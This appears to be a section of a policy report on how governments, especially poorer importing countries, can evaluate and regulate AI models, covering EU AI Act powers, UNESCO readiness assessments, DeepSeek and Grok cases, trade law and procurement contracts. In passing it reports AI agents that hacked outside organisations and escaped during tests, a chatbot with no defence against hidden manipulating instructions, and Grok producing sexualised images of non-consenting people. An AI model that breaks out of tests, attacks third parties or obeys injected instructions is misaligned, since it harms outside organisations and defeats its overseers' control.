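The largest comparison of developers' and outsiders' evaluations covers social impacts rather than weapons or hacking. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports developers issued with their models and 248 sources published later, 211 of them entirely by third parties. It looked for coverage of seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and unequal performance across groups of people. A report scored 0 for a subject it left out, 1 for a vague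 mention, 2 for a result with little explanation, and 3 for enough detail to understand the evaluation.

Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations 2.64, but this gap exaggerates the difference in quality. The researchers found the third-party evaluations by searching for peer-reviewed papers on each subject, such as bias, but included developers' reports whether or not they mentioned the subject. The scores also measure how much detail each document gave, not whether its methods were sound.

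The trend among developers is stronger evidence because it compares similar reports over time. Meta reported in detail on bias for its early Llama models but mentioned it only vaguely for its most recent release in the study. Google and Anthropic also reported less over time. Reporting on environmental costs fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023. In interviews with ten people from organisations that develop models, one said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us."

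The pattern partly helps importing countries. Third parties concentrate on popular American models and then on Chinese ones, which are the models most countries import. Outsiders can also test for bias and unequal performance without the developer's help. But only the developer can say where the training data came from or how it treated the workers who labelled the data, and just 8% of developers' reports covered that labour.

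Reuel and colleagues left out joint reports by developers and groups such as METR because these mostly cover subjects outside the study, such as biosecurity, so their figures do not measure what share of the evidence on dangerous abilities comes from developers. Anthropic's card suggests that the share is high, but it is only a single company's card.

### What the EU makes developers write down

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document those models. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Those that sign the code fill in a standard form for each model, covering its size and design, how it reaches users, the types and sources of its training data, and the computing power and energy used in training. They must keep each version of the form for ten years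 after the model goes on the market.

The most capable models also need a safety report covering the model's risks, tests and safeguards, and the developer's reasons for releasing it. Under the code, independent evaluators should test these models too. Developers can skip outside testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they have looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

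Few people have access to these documents. The Commission's AI Office receives the safety report and can ask for the form. Authorities in EU member states must go through the AI Office. Companies that build products on a model can request the parts they need. Developers publish a summary of the safety report only when needed to assess or reduce serious risks, and they may remove trade secrets and details that would weaken the safeguards.

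A Kenyan ministry has no right to the developer's information about an imported AI model, whereas the Cartagena Protocol entitles it to the exporter's file before a first shipment of genetically modified seed.

Countries outside the EU get some indirect benefit. Anthropic uses one framework to comply with both the EU code and a California law on frontier AI, and works with outside evaluators as part of it. A ministry in Nairobi can read what Anthropic publishes about these tests of a model that Kenyans also use. The benefit is smaller for open-weight models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the code in 2025, but Meta refused, and no major Chinese developer was among the first signatories. In most of the world, developers still decide what to document. According to Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated frameworks for managing frontier risks in 2025, and most such efforts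 remained voluntary.

### Readiness assessments

UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in 2021 and presents its Readiness Assessment Methodology as one of the tools for putting it into practice. According to ITEdgeNews' *UNESCO to support more than 50 countries in designing ethical AI policy*, the method examines whether a country's laws and policies are adequate and what technical skills its officials and institutions have. It assesses the government, much as UNEP's Toolkit helped countries review their laws and experts before they evaluated a crop.

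About 50 countries are working with the method, 14 of them in Latin America, according to Indice Latam. Chile finished first, in under a year, with a local consulting firm hired by UNESCO. CADE's *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment at India AI Impact Summit* credits an American charity, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, with supporting India's assessment. A law firm carried out the work and consulted more than 600 people, according to Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India’s progress and gaps in ethical AI*. UNESCO also began Ukraine's assessment with a consultancy, according to PMCG's *AI Readiness Assessment in Ukraine*. Hiring local firms leaves some experience in the country, but in companies rather than ministries.

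The results can be useful. The *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026) found that the country was working on data protection and cybersecurity laws but had no final national AI strategy. A minister can act on these findings, but they don't help decide whether a particular chatbot is safe for a Cambodian school.

UNESCO's is one of several frameworks on offer.

| Framework | What it examines | Use so far |
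|---|---|---|
| UNESCO readiness assessment | A country's laws, institutions and skills | About 50 countries |
| UNDP landscape assessment | A country's readiness to adopt AI | 26 completed in 2024–2026, 10 under way |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | An organisation's management of AI and its paperwork | Very little in poorer countries |
| Responsible AI Assessment | One AI system, with its data and safeguards | 13 systems in Africa, Asia and the Pacific |

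The UNDP figures come from *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (UNDP, 2026), and the figures in the last two rows come from *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026). Only the Responsible AI Assessment examines a working system. An ISO certificate recognizes good procedures, so a company that holds one can still sell a chatbot that gives dangerous advice.

Readiness assessments have probably not led governments to test models. Even in Chile, the most likely case, a university laboratory began checking the government's algorithms for bias in 2021, before UNESCO had developed its assessment method. None of the audits that Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe in Latin America, Africa and Asia started from a readiness assessment. They propose that UNESCO add an audit of a working system to its follow-up, which would give the next round of assessments a more practical result.

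The 13 Responsible AI Assessments show that a standard framework can lead to real scrutiny. Galdon Clavell's organisation, Eticas, developed the method with GIZ, the German development agency, and based its risk categories on UNESCO's Recommendation. The assessors examined systems such as a landslide warning model in Rwanda and a chatbot that advises farmers in Kenya and India. The chatbot's developers had checked its answers against prepared questions but had no structured defence against hidden instructions meant to manipulate it. The reviews were light, and Eticas is describing its own work, but it found problems in every system. Its published templates also make the next review cheaper.

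### Imported lists of risks

A standard test can leave out the harm that matters most locally. The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering covers nine kinds of bias, including race, religion and disability, but not caste. Anthropic reports results from this benchmark in its card for Fable 5.1, but an Indian ministry could not tell from a good score whether the model discriminates by caste.

Dias's *Closing the AI Assurance Divide* describes how Indian evaluators adapted the test. They checked the question templates by hand, changed or replaced those that did not fit, and had people confirm that the rest were relevant. Before running any experiments, they also translated the questions into seven languages, had human translators check the results, and developed new measures. This is far more work than running the original test, but less than creating a new one. Dias also interviewed 20 practitioners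 in Asia, Latin America and Africa, and argues for identifying which tools could work everywhere and which need local changes.

### Whose risks should come first?

Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that the new AI safety institutes focus on the wrong systems. They say the institutes exist to study frontier models and dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and have no mandate to examine systems already in use. Researchers have identified 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone, but Galdon Clavell and Magaard found fewer than 20 published audits and assessments of AI systems in ten years across Latin America, the Caribbean, Africa and South and Southeast Asia. Rich countries have other organisations that check such systems, but most poorer countries have only the institutes and readiness assessments.

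Their most troubling example is a Latin American system that scores 3.9 million children for risk each month. Its advertised score for ranking children by risk was 0.94 out of 1. At the threshold that triggered an alert, it missed about one in four of the children whom the authorities later separated from their families. Eticas delivered its audit in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never published it. A foreign academic centre helped develop the system, but it is not an imported frontier model, so an institute that tests only frontier models would never have examined it.

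Parts of the argument are weaker. The authors treat the *International AI Safety Report* as the work of the institutes' network, but world leaders requested it at a 2023 summit, a year before the network first met. They criticise the 2025 edition for its frontier focus, though it also covered bias, privacy and environmental effects. The criticism fits the 2026 edition better, because Bengio and colleagues dropped those subjects to concentrate on frontier risks. The network's joint tests have also included Kenyan fraud tasks, though they tested models in a simulation rather than a product in use. Eticas sells audits and would benefit if funders required them, as the authors recommend. The authors disclose the firm's commercial work, and their count of published audits does not depend on it.

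The main reply is that severe risks cross borders and need shared methods. A criminal can use an American model to attack a hospital that has never bought any AI, and a dangerous virus would not stay in the country where someone made it. Poorer countries also have some part in the shared work. In a foreword to the 2026 report, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw linked safety to inclusion and fair access to computing power. Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, India and Indonesia were among the countries that nominated advisers to the report, but the advisers gave only technical feedback, and the independent writing team had full discretion over the content.

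The reply justifies having frontier institutes, but it does not show that Kenya should spend its small budget on the same work, when Kenya's test of a clinic chatbot might be the only one anyone runs. Galdon Clavell and Magaard are therefore right about what most national teams should put first, though they undervalue the frontier work those teams can borrow.

### Do ministries decide on the strength of a system card?

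Governments' reliance on developer data is well documented in biosafety, but less so for AI. Developers run most of the tests reported in their own model cards, outsiders cannot repeat some of them, and dozens of governments have adopted UNESCO's method. Reuel and colleagues say policymakers and users commonly rely on published results instead of running their own tests, but they did not survey governments.

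Officials probably rely on developers for evidence on biological weapons and advanced hacking, since few have any other source. The US government is starting to gather its own evidence, but other countries cannot read it. A 2026 executive order set up classified tests of models' hacking abilities, giving the government access to a model for up to 30 days before its developer releases it to selected partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the director of the National Security Agency both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside check. Biosafety officials, by comparison, can read one another's risk assessments in the Clearing-House.

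The parallel is weaker for everyday uses. A biosafety office that trusted a company's dossier had at least looked at it. Taiwan's inspection of Chinese chatbots shows that a government can collect its own evidence, but a ministry that doesn't may not read the system card either. It may choose a chatbot on price or because staff already use it. Britain, Chile and the cities of Amsterdam and Helsinki have public registers or repositories of the algorithms that public bodies use, but knowing that a system is in use does not show what evidence officials read before they bought it.

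## Can a government demand access to a model, and act on what it finds?

A government can demand access to a model only if its law allows it, and even then the developer's home government may interfere. Britain has no law that compels access, and in autumn 2026 its AI Security Institute temporarily lost early access to new American models. Governments can act much more easily against a product that people already use.

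### Seventeen days of waiting

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 at the start of September without giving it to the UK AI Security Institute. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had limited the model to a set of American organisations and was working with the US government to widen access. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them.

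A senior American official told Politico that the United States wanted to secure its own systems before partners saw the models, and that the same policy applied to every new frontier model, "because they're American companies". There were some grounds for caution, since the institute had lost control of a hacking test in July. But Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) shows that the three September models had already launched when the request became public. The institute could presumably test the public versions like any other customer while it waited for the fuller access it usually gets before release.

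On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. Neither the companies nor Trump's representatives immediately responded to Reuters' request for comment (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. The institute tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release in November, so access did resume.

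Bloomberg describes the institute as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body, but its money and expertise did not protect it. It had no legal claim on the models, and Anthropic appears to have gone along with the White House. The institute could not look up the American rules either. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration had not published the voluntary testing framework it finalised in August.

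Parliament could make access a condition of selling a model in Britain. That would give the institute a legal right to demand access from companies, but it would not bind the US government. If a US order forbade Anthropic to share a model and a British law required it to, the company would have to break one of them or leave the British market. Anthropic obeyed the US government earlier in 2026, when it shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide.

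### What the EU can demand

The European Union's AI Act, which has no British equivalent, covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The European Commission has been able to enforce those rules through its AI Office since 2 August 2026.

| Power | When the Commission can use it | Reported use by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Request information | To check whether a company complies | More than 30 companies |
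| Evaluate a model | If that information is insufficient, or to investigate a serious risk across the EU | None |
| Request safeguards | After an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern | None |
| Restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Where necessary and appropriate | None |
| Block a model temporarily | In urgent cases, on initial evidence of a breach | None |
| Impose a fine | After a breach, including a refusal to give information or access | None |

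The European Commission's power to evaluate models comes from *Article 92*, which mentions access through an API and to source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which set out detailed rules in July 2026, also lets the Commission ask for a model's weights, the computers that host it and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can make the company switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do, which keeps the test questions private.

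The same rules deal with conflicts of interest among outside experts. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months, and any resources the expert shares with them. A research team that had tested OpenAI's models using free credits from OpenAI should expect questions about those credits.

The 2026 amendments to the Act, in force since 27 July, also extended the AI Office's authority beyond models to some products built on them. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains that the office has sole responsibility for a product when the same company, or group of companies, makes both it and the underlying model. A frontier lab's chatbot would normally qualify. National authorities keep responsibility for several sensitive areas, including law enforcement, border management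 and the courts. The amendments also let the office inspect premises, accept binding commitments from companies and impose penalties that grow until a company complies.

On paper, these powers satisfy most of the conditions for a meaningful assessment. The Commission can choose its own methods, obtain what it needs to repeat a test, and block a model if the result is bad enough. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

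### What the EU has done so far

The AI Office began with formal requests for information, which it sent on 24 August to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Office asked how the companies secure their models, let outsiders test them and monitor their use.

The Commission has since been investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked outside organisations during tests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). These organisations included Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Britain's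 institute has no equivalent power when a company's voluntary answers are insufficient.

Lawyers disagree about how far the Commission can go in these cases. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the agents escaped during tests. The Commission replies that a developer's duties run from the start of a model's main training until its retirement. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, who describes the Act as product legislation and sees no consensus on models not yet sold. The Commission's reading is easier to defend for a model the company also offers in the EU than for one it never releases. An importing country that copied the Act could avoid this dispute by stating whether its rules cover tests that harm people outside the company.

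Companies also replace models quickly, which makes enforcement difficult. A company facing a fine has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, and Anthropic replaced version 5.1 of its leading models after ten weeks. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a company can simply say it has shut down the model and now uses another. The power to block a model temporarily may therefore be more useful than the power to recall it.

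The AI Office also has few staff for this work. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) counted 36 people in its evaluation unit, roughly one for each company that received a request in August. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, gives the Commission's own figure as over 40 in the AI safety unit. A European Commission panel of 60 independent experts can advise the staff and warn of serious risks. Most governments could not match this, so their laws would have to require less.

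### Germany's choices

Germany decided in June 2026 to create an AI Security Institute. Four cities are competing to host it, but *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) argues that the institute's mandate matters far more than its location. The digital industry association Bitkom wants a research body that concentrates on threats from frontier models and stays out of regulation. Researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence want it to also cover privacy, ethics and the use of AI in work, health care and policing.

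Wählisch also asks what should happen when the institute finds a serious danger. The government has to decide which authority can demand a correction, when to involve the cybersecurity agency or the EU's AI Office, and when to tell the public. A body that relies on companies for access may hesitate to criticise them. A company can also mention government testing in its reports without disclosing what the testers found.

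Germany's market authorities can ask the Commission to use its powers over a model, an option Britain gave up when it left the EU. The institute could pass a finding to the Commission through them and leave the AI Office to demand access. It could then be blunter with companies. But the Commission would decide whether to act, and Germany would compete with 26 other member states for the attention of a small unit.

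### DeepSeek and the privacy regulators

Countries without an AI law have used older laws, and data protection law has been the quickest. Italy's privacy regulator wrote to DeepSeek on 28 January 2025, days after the company's chatbot became popular worldwide. It asked what personal data the company collected, where the data came from, what the legal basis was for using it, and whether it was stored in China. DeepSeek answered that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the regulator called the reply wholly insufficient and ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data.

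The regulator relied on the company's own answer as evidence and did not test the model. It also obtained no improvement at that stage. The app had already disappeared from Italian app stores, so new users could not install it, but anyone could still download DeepSeek's open weights.

Italy's competition authority had more success with consumer law. In June 2025 it opened a case over whether DeepSeek clearly warned users that the chatbot could invent facts. The company, which had at first denied that European law applied to it, offered binding commitments that included a modest change, clearer warnings in Italian. The authority closed the case around the end of the year.

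South Korea's privacy regulator analysed what the DeepSeek app sent and to whom, and found that it passed data to a company linked to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. DeepSeek admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean law, appointed a local representative and suspended new downloads on 15 February 2025. People who already had the app could keep using it.

In April the regulator reported that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without their consent. The data sent to the ByteDance affiliate included users' prompts. DeepSeek stopped sending the prompts, published a privacy policy in Korean and let users opt out of having their conversations used for training. Downloads resumed on 28 April.

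The Korean case is the better example for a small regulator to follow. Like Taiwan's inspection, it needed no help from the developer, and its findings were specific enough for DeepSeek to fix the problems. But the regulator examined only how the app handled data, not whether the chatbot gave safe medical advice or helped with fraud.

### Grok and the power to block

Indonesia and Malaysia went further in January 2026 and completely blocked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Users of the social network X had been asking it to undress women and children in photographs. Indonesia cut off access on 10 January, and Malaysia followed a day later.

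Malaysia's communications regulator had sent notices to X and xAI on 3 and 8 January. It said their replies relied mainly on user reports of abuse and did not address the product's design. Indonesia's communications ministry cited initial findings that Grok lacked effective safeguards against making pornography from real people's photographs. In both countries the main evidence was misuse that anyone could see on X, and Malaysia also relied on the companies' replies. Neither government published a systematic test of the model.

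X first limited image generation on the network to paying users. On 14 January it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people on X to put them in revealing clothes, whether or not the user paid. Malaysia restored access on 23 January after X told it about the new safeguards. Indonesia restored access on 1 February, on condition that the company kept its promises. Regulators in Britain, the EU and California were also pressing the company, so the two governments were not solely responsible for the changes.

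The governments also had little public evidence that the repair worked. In the days after the announcement, nine Reuters reporters tested Grok's own chatbot with photographs of themselves and one another. It produced sexualised images in 45 of 55 attempts, often after the reporters had told it that the person did not consent. X's promise about public posts did not clearly cover the chatbot. A ministry could run the same test in an afternoon with staff volunteers, and make passing it a condition for lifting a block.

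Blocking was justified here even without a test because the harm was obvious and growing by the hour. It would be harder to justify for a fault that officials can only suspect, such as a chatbot sometimes giving the wrong drug dose.

### Source code in trade agreements

Some trade agreements limit what a government can demand before it lets a product in. The United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), in effect since 2020, forbids each country to require access to the source code of software from another member, or to an algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition for importing, selling or using the software. Governments wrote such clauses mainly to stop countries from forcing foreign companies to hand technology to local rivals, a real danger for a company whose code is its main asset.

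The USMCA makes an exception for regulators and courts, which can order a company to provide code or an algorithm for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case, as long as they protect it from disclosure. A privacy regulator with a complaint about a chatbot could use this exception. A rule requiring every developer to submit its code before launch would be much harder to fit within it. But officials may need to see the code to learn whether there is anything to investigate.

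Trade agreements differ in how far they stop governments from demanding source code. The ban in the CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement, covers only mass-market software, excludes software for critical infrastructure and does not mention algorithms. The EU's agreement with New Zealand, in force since 2024, allows regulators to examine source code before or after a product goes on sale, including to check for bias. In 2023 the United States stopped supporting a ban in talks at the World Trade Organization (WTO), and the text that negotiators settled on in 2024 left it out. But the trade agreement that the United States and Malaysia signed in October 2025 again bars Malaysia from demanding source code from American companies as a condition of doing business.

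These clauses probably affect AI evaluation less than their wording suggests. An evaluator who sends questions through an API never sees any code. Weights are a harder case. They come from training and nobody writes them as source code, but a company could argue that they express an algorithm, which the USMCA defines broadly as a sequence of steps for solving a problem. No trade panel has settled the question. A government that wants to avoid a dispute can require all developers to allow testing of their models' behaviour, and ask for code or weights only when investigating a particular product.

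### Why Mexico lost over maize

A country can also lose a trade dispute for refusing a product without assessing it first. In February 2023 Mexico banned genetically modified maize in tortillas and dough and told its agencies to phase it out of other food and animal feed. The United States challenged both measures under the USMCA, and on 20 December 2024 a panel upheld all seven US claims.

The USMCA requires food-safety measures to be based on international standards or on a risk assessment. Mexico had collected many scientific studies and argued that its people faced a special risk because they eat so much maize, often with little processing. The panel found that these studies did not amount to a risk assessment. It did not have to decide whether modified maize was safe, because Mexico had not done the risk assessment needed to justify a ban.

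Mexico's argument about diet was sensible, much like the South African experts' point about maize porridge. But officials still had to show what harm eating that much modified maize might cause, and how likely that harm was. The panel accepted that Mexico's concerns about health and native maize were sincere, and suggested that it pursue them through a proper risk assessment.

Critics can fairly object that this puts the burden of proof on the importing country, which may have less money and data than the exporter. The Cartagena Protocol lets a government act despite scientific uncertainty, but the United States never joined it, and the panel applied the USMCA. Mexico withdrew the measures in February 2025. A month later it amended its constitution to ban the planting of genetically modified maize, an issue the American case had not covered.

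### Does the same reasoning apply to a chatbot?

The maize ruling does not directly bind a government that wants to restrict AI. The panel applied rules on food safety and on plant and animal health, which do not cover chatbots. A hosted model is more likely to count as a service, and trade law usually does not explicitly require a risk assessment for services.

Evidence can still decide such a case. In 2005 the WTO's appeal judges ruled on American laws that stopped companies in Antigua and Barbuda from offering online gambling to Americans. The judges accepted that the laws were necessary to protect public morals, but the United States lost on another point because it had not shown that it applied them equally to American companies that took online bets on horse races. A government that blocked a foreign chatbot to protect privacy or public morals could also be asked whether the block was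 necessary and whether it treated local products the same way.

Test results would help it answer both. Suppose Kenya restricted an American chatbot in clinics because it gave dangerous answers to 5% of Kiswahili questions. Kenya would have a strong case if it had tested Chinese and Kenyan products with the same questions and applied the same limit to all of them, but a weak one if it had tested only the American product, as Taiwan tested only Chinese apps. This matters less for the many governments that have made few commitments on digital services, and governments can also invoke national security. A government usually has still more freedom when it decides not to buy a chatbot for its own clinics.

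### What a large market can and cannot obtain

The EU can ask for a model's weights because few companies want to lose about 450 million potential users. Companies can still withhold a product, though. In 2024, Meta said it would not give the EU its next model that handled both images and text, and blamed unpredictable regulation. A country with a small market has to expect this more often, because legal advice there may cost a company more than leaving would.

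Blocking gave Indonesia and Malaysia influence without an AI law or a testing laboratory. It works best when the fault is visible, the company can fix it quickly, and the company gains money or attention from the product in that country. X could add a filter within days. But a block hurts people who use the product for ordinary work, and determined users can often get around it through a foreign connection. The harm grows as schools and hospitals come to depend on a model, so the threat of a block is most credible early on.

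A government that has a large market or can block a model still cannot remove open weights that people have already downloaded. It also has no sure way to see a closed model before release if the developer's home government objects. Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026) described American officials dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The EU could fine a developer for obeying such an instruction, or keep the model off its market, but neither would give it the model to test.

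## How could national AI evaluation avoid the same weaknesses?

A country could avoid most of these weaknesses by paying a small permanent team from its own budget, building tests around decisions it already has to make, and requiring access to data in its purchase contracts. Experience with modified crops and medicines provides some support for each step. Money is the main obstacle, since the UN's targets for AI in poorer countries far exceed the commitments on record.

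### Who should pay the staff?

Adan and colleagues want international bodies to fund evaluation institutions in Africa for several years at a time, with their own computers and authority over what they test. They also ask developers and cloud companies for renewable, multi-year access. Longer grants would have helped the biosafety offices whose work stopped between projects, but even a five-year grant ends. It is safer to pay permanent staff from the national budget and use donors' money for one-time expenses, such as a set of Kikuyu medical questions or a training placement abroad. The institute could then lose a donor's project, as happened when USAID left, without losing its staff.

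Nearly all members of the Cartagena Protocol have permanent biosafety staff, but only about a third report reliable funding. Dias points out that governments facing hunger or ethnic violence have more urgent uses for their money, and that many officials believe testing slows AI adoption. A finance ministry is more likely to pay for a team that has already helped it avoid a bad contract.

Domestic funding can also threaten an institute's independence. A health minister who has just bought a chatbot may not want the institute to report that it recommends the wrong doses for children. The law that sets up the institute can give its director a fixed term and require it to publish results within, say, 60 days, but it can't stop a later government from cutting the budget.

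Supplier fees are another possible source of funding. The European Medicines Agency gets roughly nine-tenths of its budget from the companies it regulates, so fees can support a permanent body. An AI institute has no applicants to charge, but companies bidding for public contracts are in a similar position to applicants. If a government spent $20 million a year on AI products, a 2% charge on those purchases would raise $400,000.

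Critics of medicines regulators argue that agencies funded by company fees come to treat those companies as customers. A government can reduce this risk by charging every supplier the same percentage, whether or not its product passes, and collecting the money through the treasury. Suppliers would probably raise their prices to cover the charge, so the government would pay much of it. The advantage is that the institute's income would grow with the amount of AI the government buys.

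### Conditions for accepting outside help

Most small institutes will still need help from foreign partners. Adan and colleagues propose five conditions for joint tests and access programmes, and apply them to Kenya's part in the 2025 exercise on AI agents.

| Question | Condition | Kenya's position |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides what counts as harm and how to score it? | Each participant leads at least one type of harm or group of tasks, including the scoring | Partly met: Kenya wrote fraud tasks but did not set the scoring |
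| Who controls the computers, data, money and models? | Each participant gets its own access to models and computing | Not met: the tests ran on the lead institute's platform |
| On what terms, and for how long? | Participants have written terms that last several years | No public evidence |
| Is the test rigorous, and does it suit the places it is about? | Tasks reflect participants' own risks, and someone checks the automated judges in each language | Partly met: Kenya added local tasks, but the judges were among the least reliable in Kiswahili |
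| Can participants publish, repeat and continue the work? | Participants may publish separately and keep using the data and tools they helped build | Partly met: Kenyans are co-authors but have no documented right to rerun the tests |

A government can use the table as a checklist before it signs an agreement. Giving Kenya the right to keep data and tools costs the lead institute almost nothing, and it would let Kenya test next year's models without waiting for another exercise.

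The first condition is harder to defend, because if ten members each set their own scoring, their results will be difficult to compare, and comparison is one of the main benefits of testing together. A reasonable compromise is to score every task under the common rules and let the country that wrote it publish a second score under its own rules. The conditions also don't cover who will use the results.

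### Starting from a purchase

Developing countries have objected to receiving ready-made rules. Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), a Reuters report, says the Democratic Republic of Congo's foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, told the UN Security Council that these countries should not simply be given standards they had little part in writing. The Tony Blair Institute's *How Leaders in the Global South Can Devise AI Regulation* (2025) similarly warns that governments cannot copy AI rules from one another, and advises them to start by asking what they are regulating and why. That is the right place to start, even though the institute, which advises leaders in more than 45 countries, then offers them its own five-step process.

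Dias would start with a national assessment of AI risks, then list the qualities to test for. This would involve sociologists, journalists and affected communities as well as engineers. But a country with little money should start with a single decision, because a broad survey could repeat the experience of the biosafety framework projects. Those projects spent their first six months listing laws and experts, and often ended with a plan that nobody carried out.

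Suppose a health ministry plans to buy a chatbot for 300 rural clinics. The evaluators ask officials which findings would stop the purchase or limit how nurses may use the product. Officials name wrong doses for children, failure to send an emergency case to hospital, and leaks of patients' details. The team writes tests for those three faults and agrees on a pass mark for each before anyone sees a result. It postpones tests for copyright and election propaganda. When the education ministry wants a tutoring app the following year, the team reuses the privacy test and writes new ones for the rest. After several purchases, the country has its own collection of tests, each of which has informed a decision.

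Singapore tried something close to this in 2025, when it paired 17 organisations using AI, across ten industries, with 16 specialist testers. Dias reports that the pilot showed the value of testing whole products, and that the right test depends heavily on how the product is used. For example, an error rate that is tolerable in customer service may be too high for a clinic.

Evaluators who start from a decision can still adapt existing tests. The Indian group Tattle Civic Tech asked Hindi-speaking social workers, journalists and others to adapt two international safety benchmarks to hate speech and sex-related crimes in India. They produced about 1,000 prompts and found gaps in the original benchmarks.

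Working on a real purchase is also better training than a short course. AI Safety Asia, a non-profit organisation, has taught Indonesian officials about AI risks in a two-day course for one group and a four-day course for another. These courses are about as long as the biosafety workshops that built little lasting skill.

Assessments tied to government purchases would miss some harms. No ministry buys the free chatbot that a teenager asks about self-harm, or the model that a fraudster uses to write messages. Dias's national survey would be more likely to find these harms. An institute could reserve about a fifth of its time for problems that hospitals, police and the public report.

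### How this would have changed the biosafety projects

In 2002, just as many framework projects were getting under way, food shortages forced governments in southern Africa to decide quickly whether to accept American maize that might be genetically modified. Zambia refused it. Malawi, Mozambique and Zimbabwe accepted it on condition that it was milled first, so that people couldn't plant the kernels.

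A project that started from this decision, rather than from an 18-month plan to draft a law, could have had a plant health inspector, a food safety official and a maize breeder spend the first month on the shipment. They would have asked whether farmers were likely to plant the grain, how much of it people would eat, and what milling would cost. They could have looked up other governments' assessments and used the Protocol's interim rules as a legal basis. They would have ended with a written decision, with reasons, to use as a model for the next one.

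Countries with no decision to make could have waited. Namibia might have trained two inspectors who also had other duties, and asked for more help when a company applied. Guatemala could have put off creating committees that it might struggle to staff. Donors would have needed to keep money available for short-notice requests, which is harder to administer than giving every country a similar grant.

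This approach carries a legal risk, because a company may be able to challenge a government's refusal in court if the country has no biosafety law. Some countries did need legislation early, but a team that had handled two or three cases would have known better which powers and committees the law needed to include.

### Getting data through the contract

No treaty requires an AI developer to send an importing country a file on its model, but a supplier that wants a contract has a reason to send one. In *The Differentiated Global South*, Cai and Guan (2026) recommend clauses against lock-in in developing countries' agreements with outside partners. They argue that real inclusion requires the ability to evaluate models and regulate procurement, not just representation. Both work at a Fudan University centre that helped found a UN-backed AI training network, so they have an interest in such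 programmes. But the clauses they recommend would bind Chinese suppliers as much as American ones.

A contract for the clinic chatbot could include six terms.

| Term | What the supplier agrees to | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed version | Name the exact version, and give 30 days' notice before changing the model, its filters or its hidden instructions | The test result describes the product nurses use |
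| Raw results | Hand over the questions, answers and scores behind every safety claim in the bid, including failed runs | Evaluators can look for errors and omissions |
| Test account | Give evaluators free use of the product exactly as clinics will receive it | The institute can repeat tests at little cost |
| Permission | Allow testing, comparison with rivals and publication | Nobody has to worry about the usual terms of service |
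| Fault reports | Tell the ministry about serious failures in other countries | Problems found elsewhere reach local clinics |
| Exit | Return the ministry's data in a usable form, and accept cancellation if a later version fails | The ministry can act on a bad result |

In the South African maize case, the company's critics needed a court order to see its local field-trial data. A ministry can avoid a similar dispute over an AI model by asking for the raw test results before it signs a contract. In return, it should agree to keep the test questions confidential.

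Evaluators can then check a sample. Suppose the supplier submits 2,000 answers in Kiswahili and marks them all as safe. Clinicians score a random selection without seeing the supplier's marks. If 5% of the answers are dangerous, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one dangerous answer, because 1 − 0.95⁶⁰ is about 0.95. If only 1% are dangerous, the sample needs to be about 300 for the same chance, which takes 25 hours to score at five minutes an answer.

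Next, the team asks the product itself the same 300 questions. A few answers may differ simply because a model's answers vary, but if the supplier reported almost no failures and the team finds 5%, the supplier has to explain the difference. The team also asks questions the supplier has never seen, about local drug names, national treatment guidelines and the way patients describe symptoms. According to the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, the UN's scientific panel on AI found that test sets developed with native speakers let countries assess how AI performs in their own languages and circumstances.

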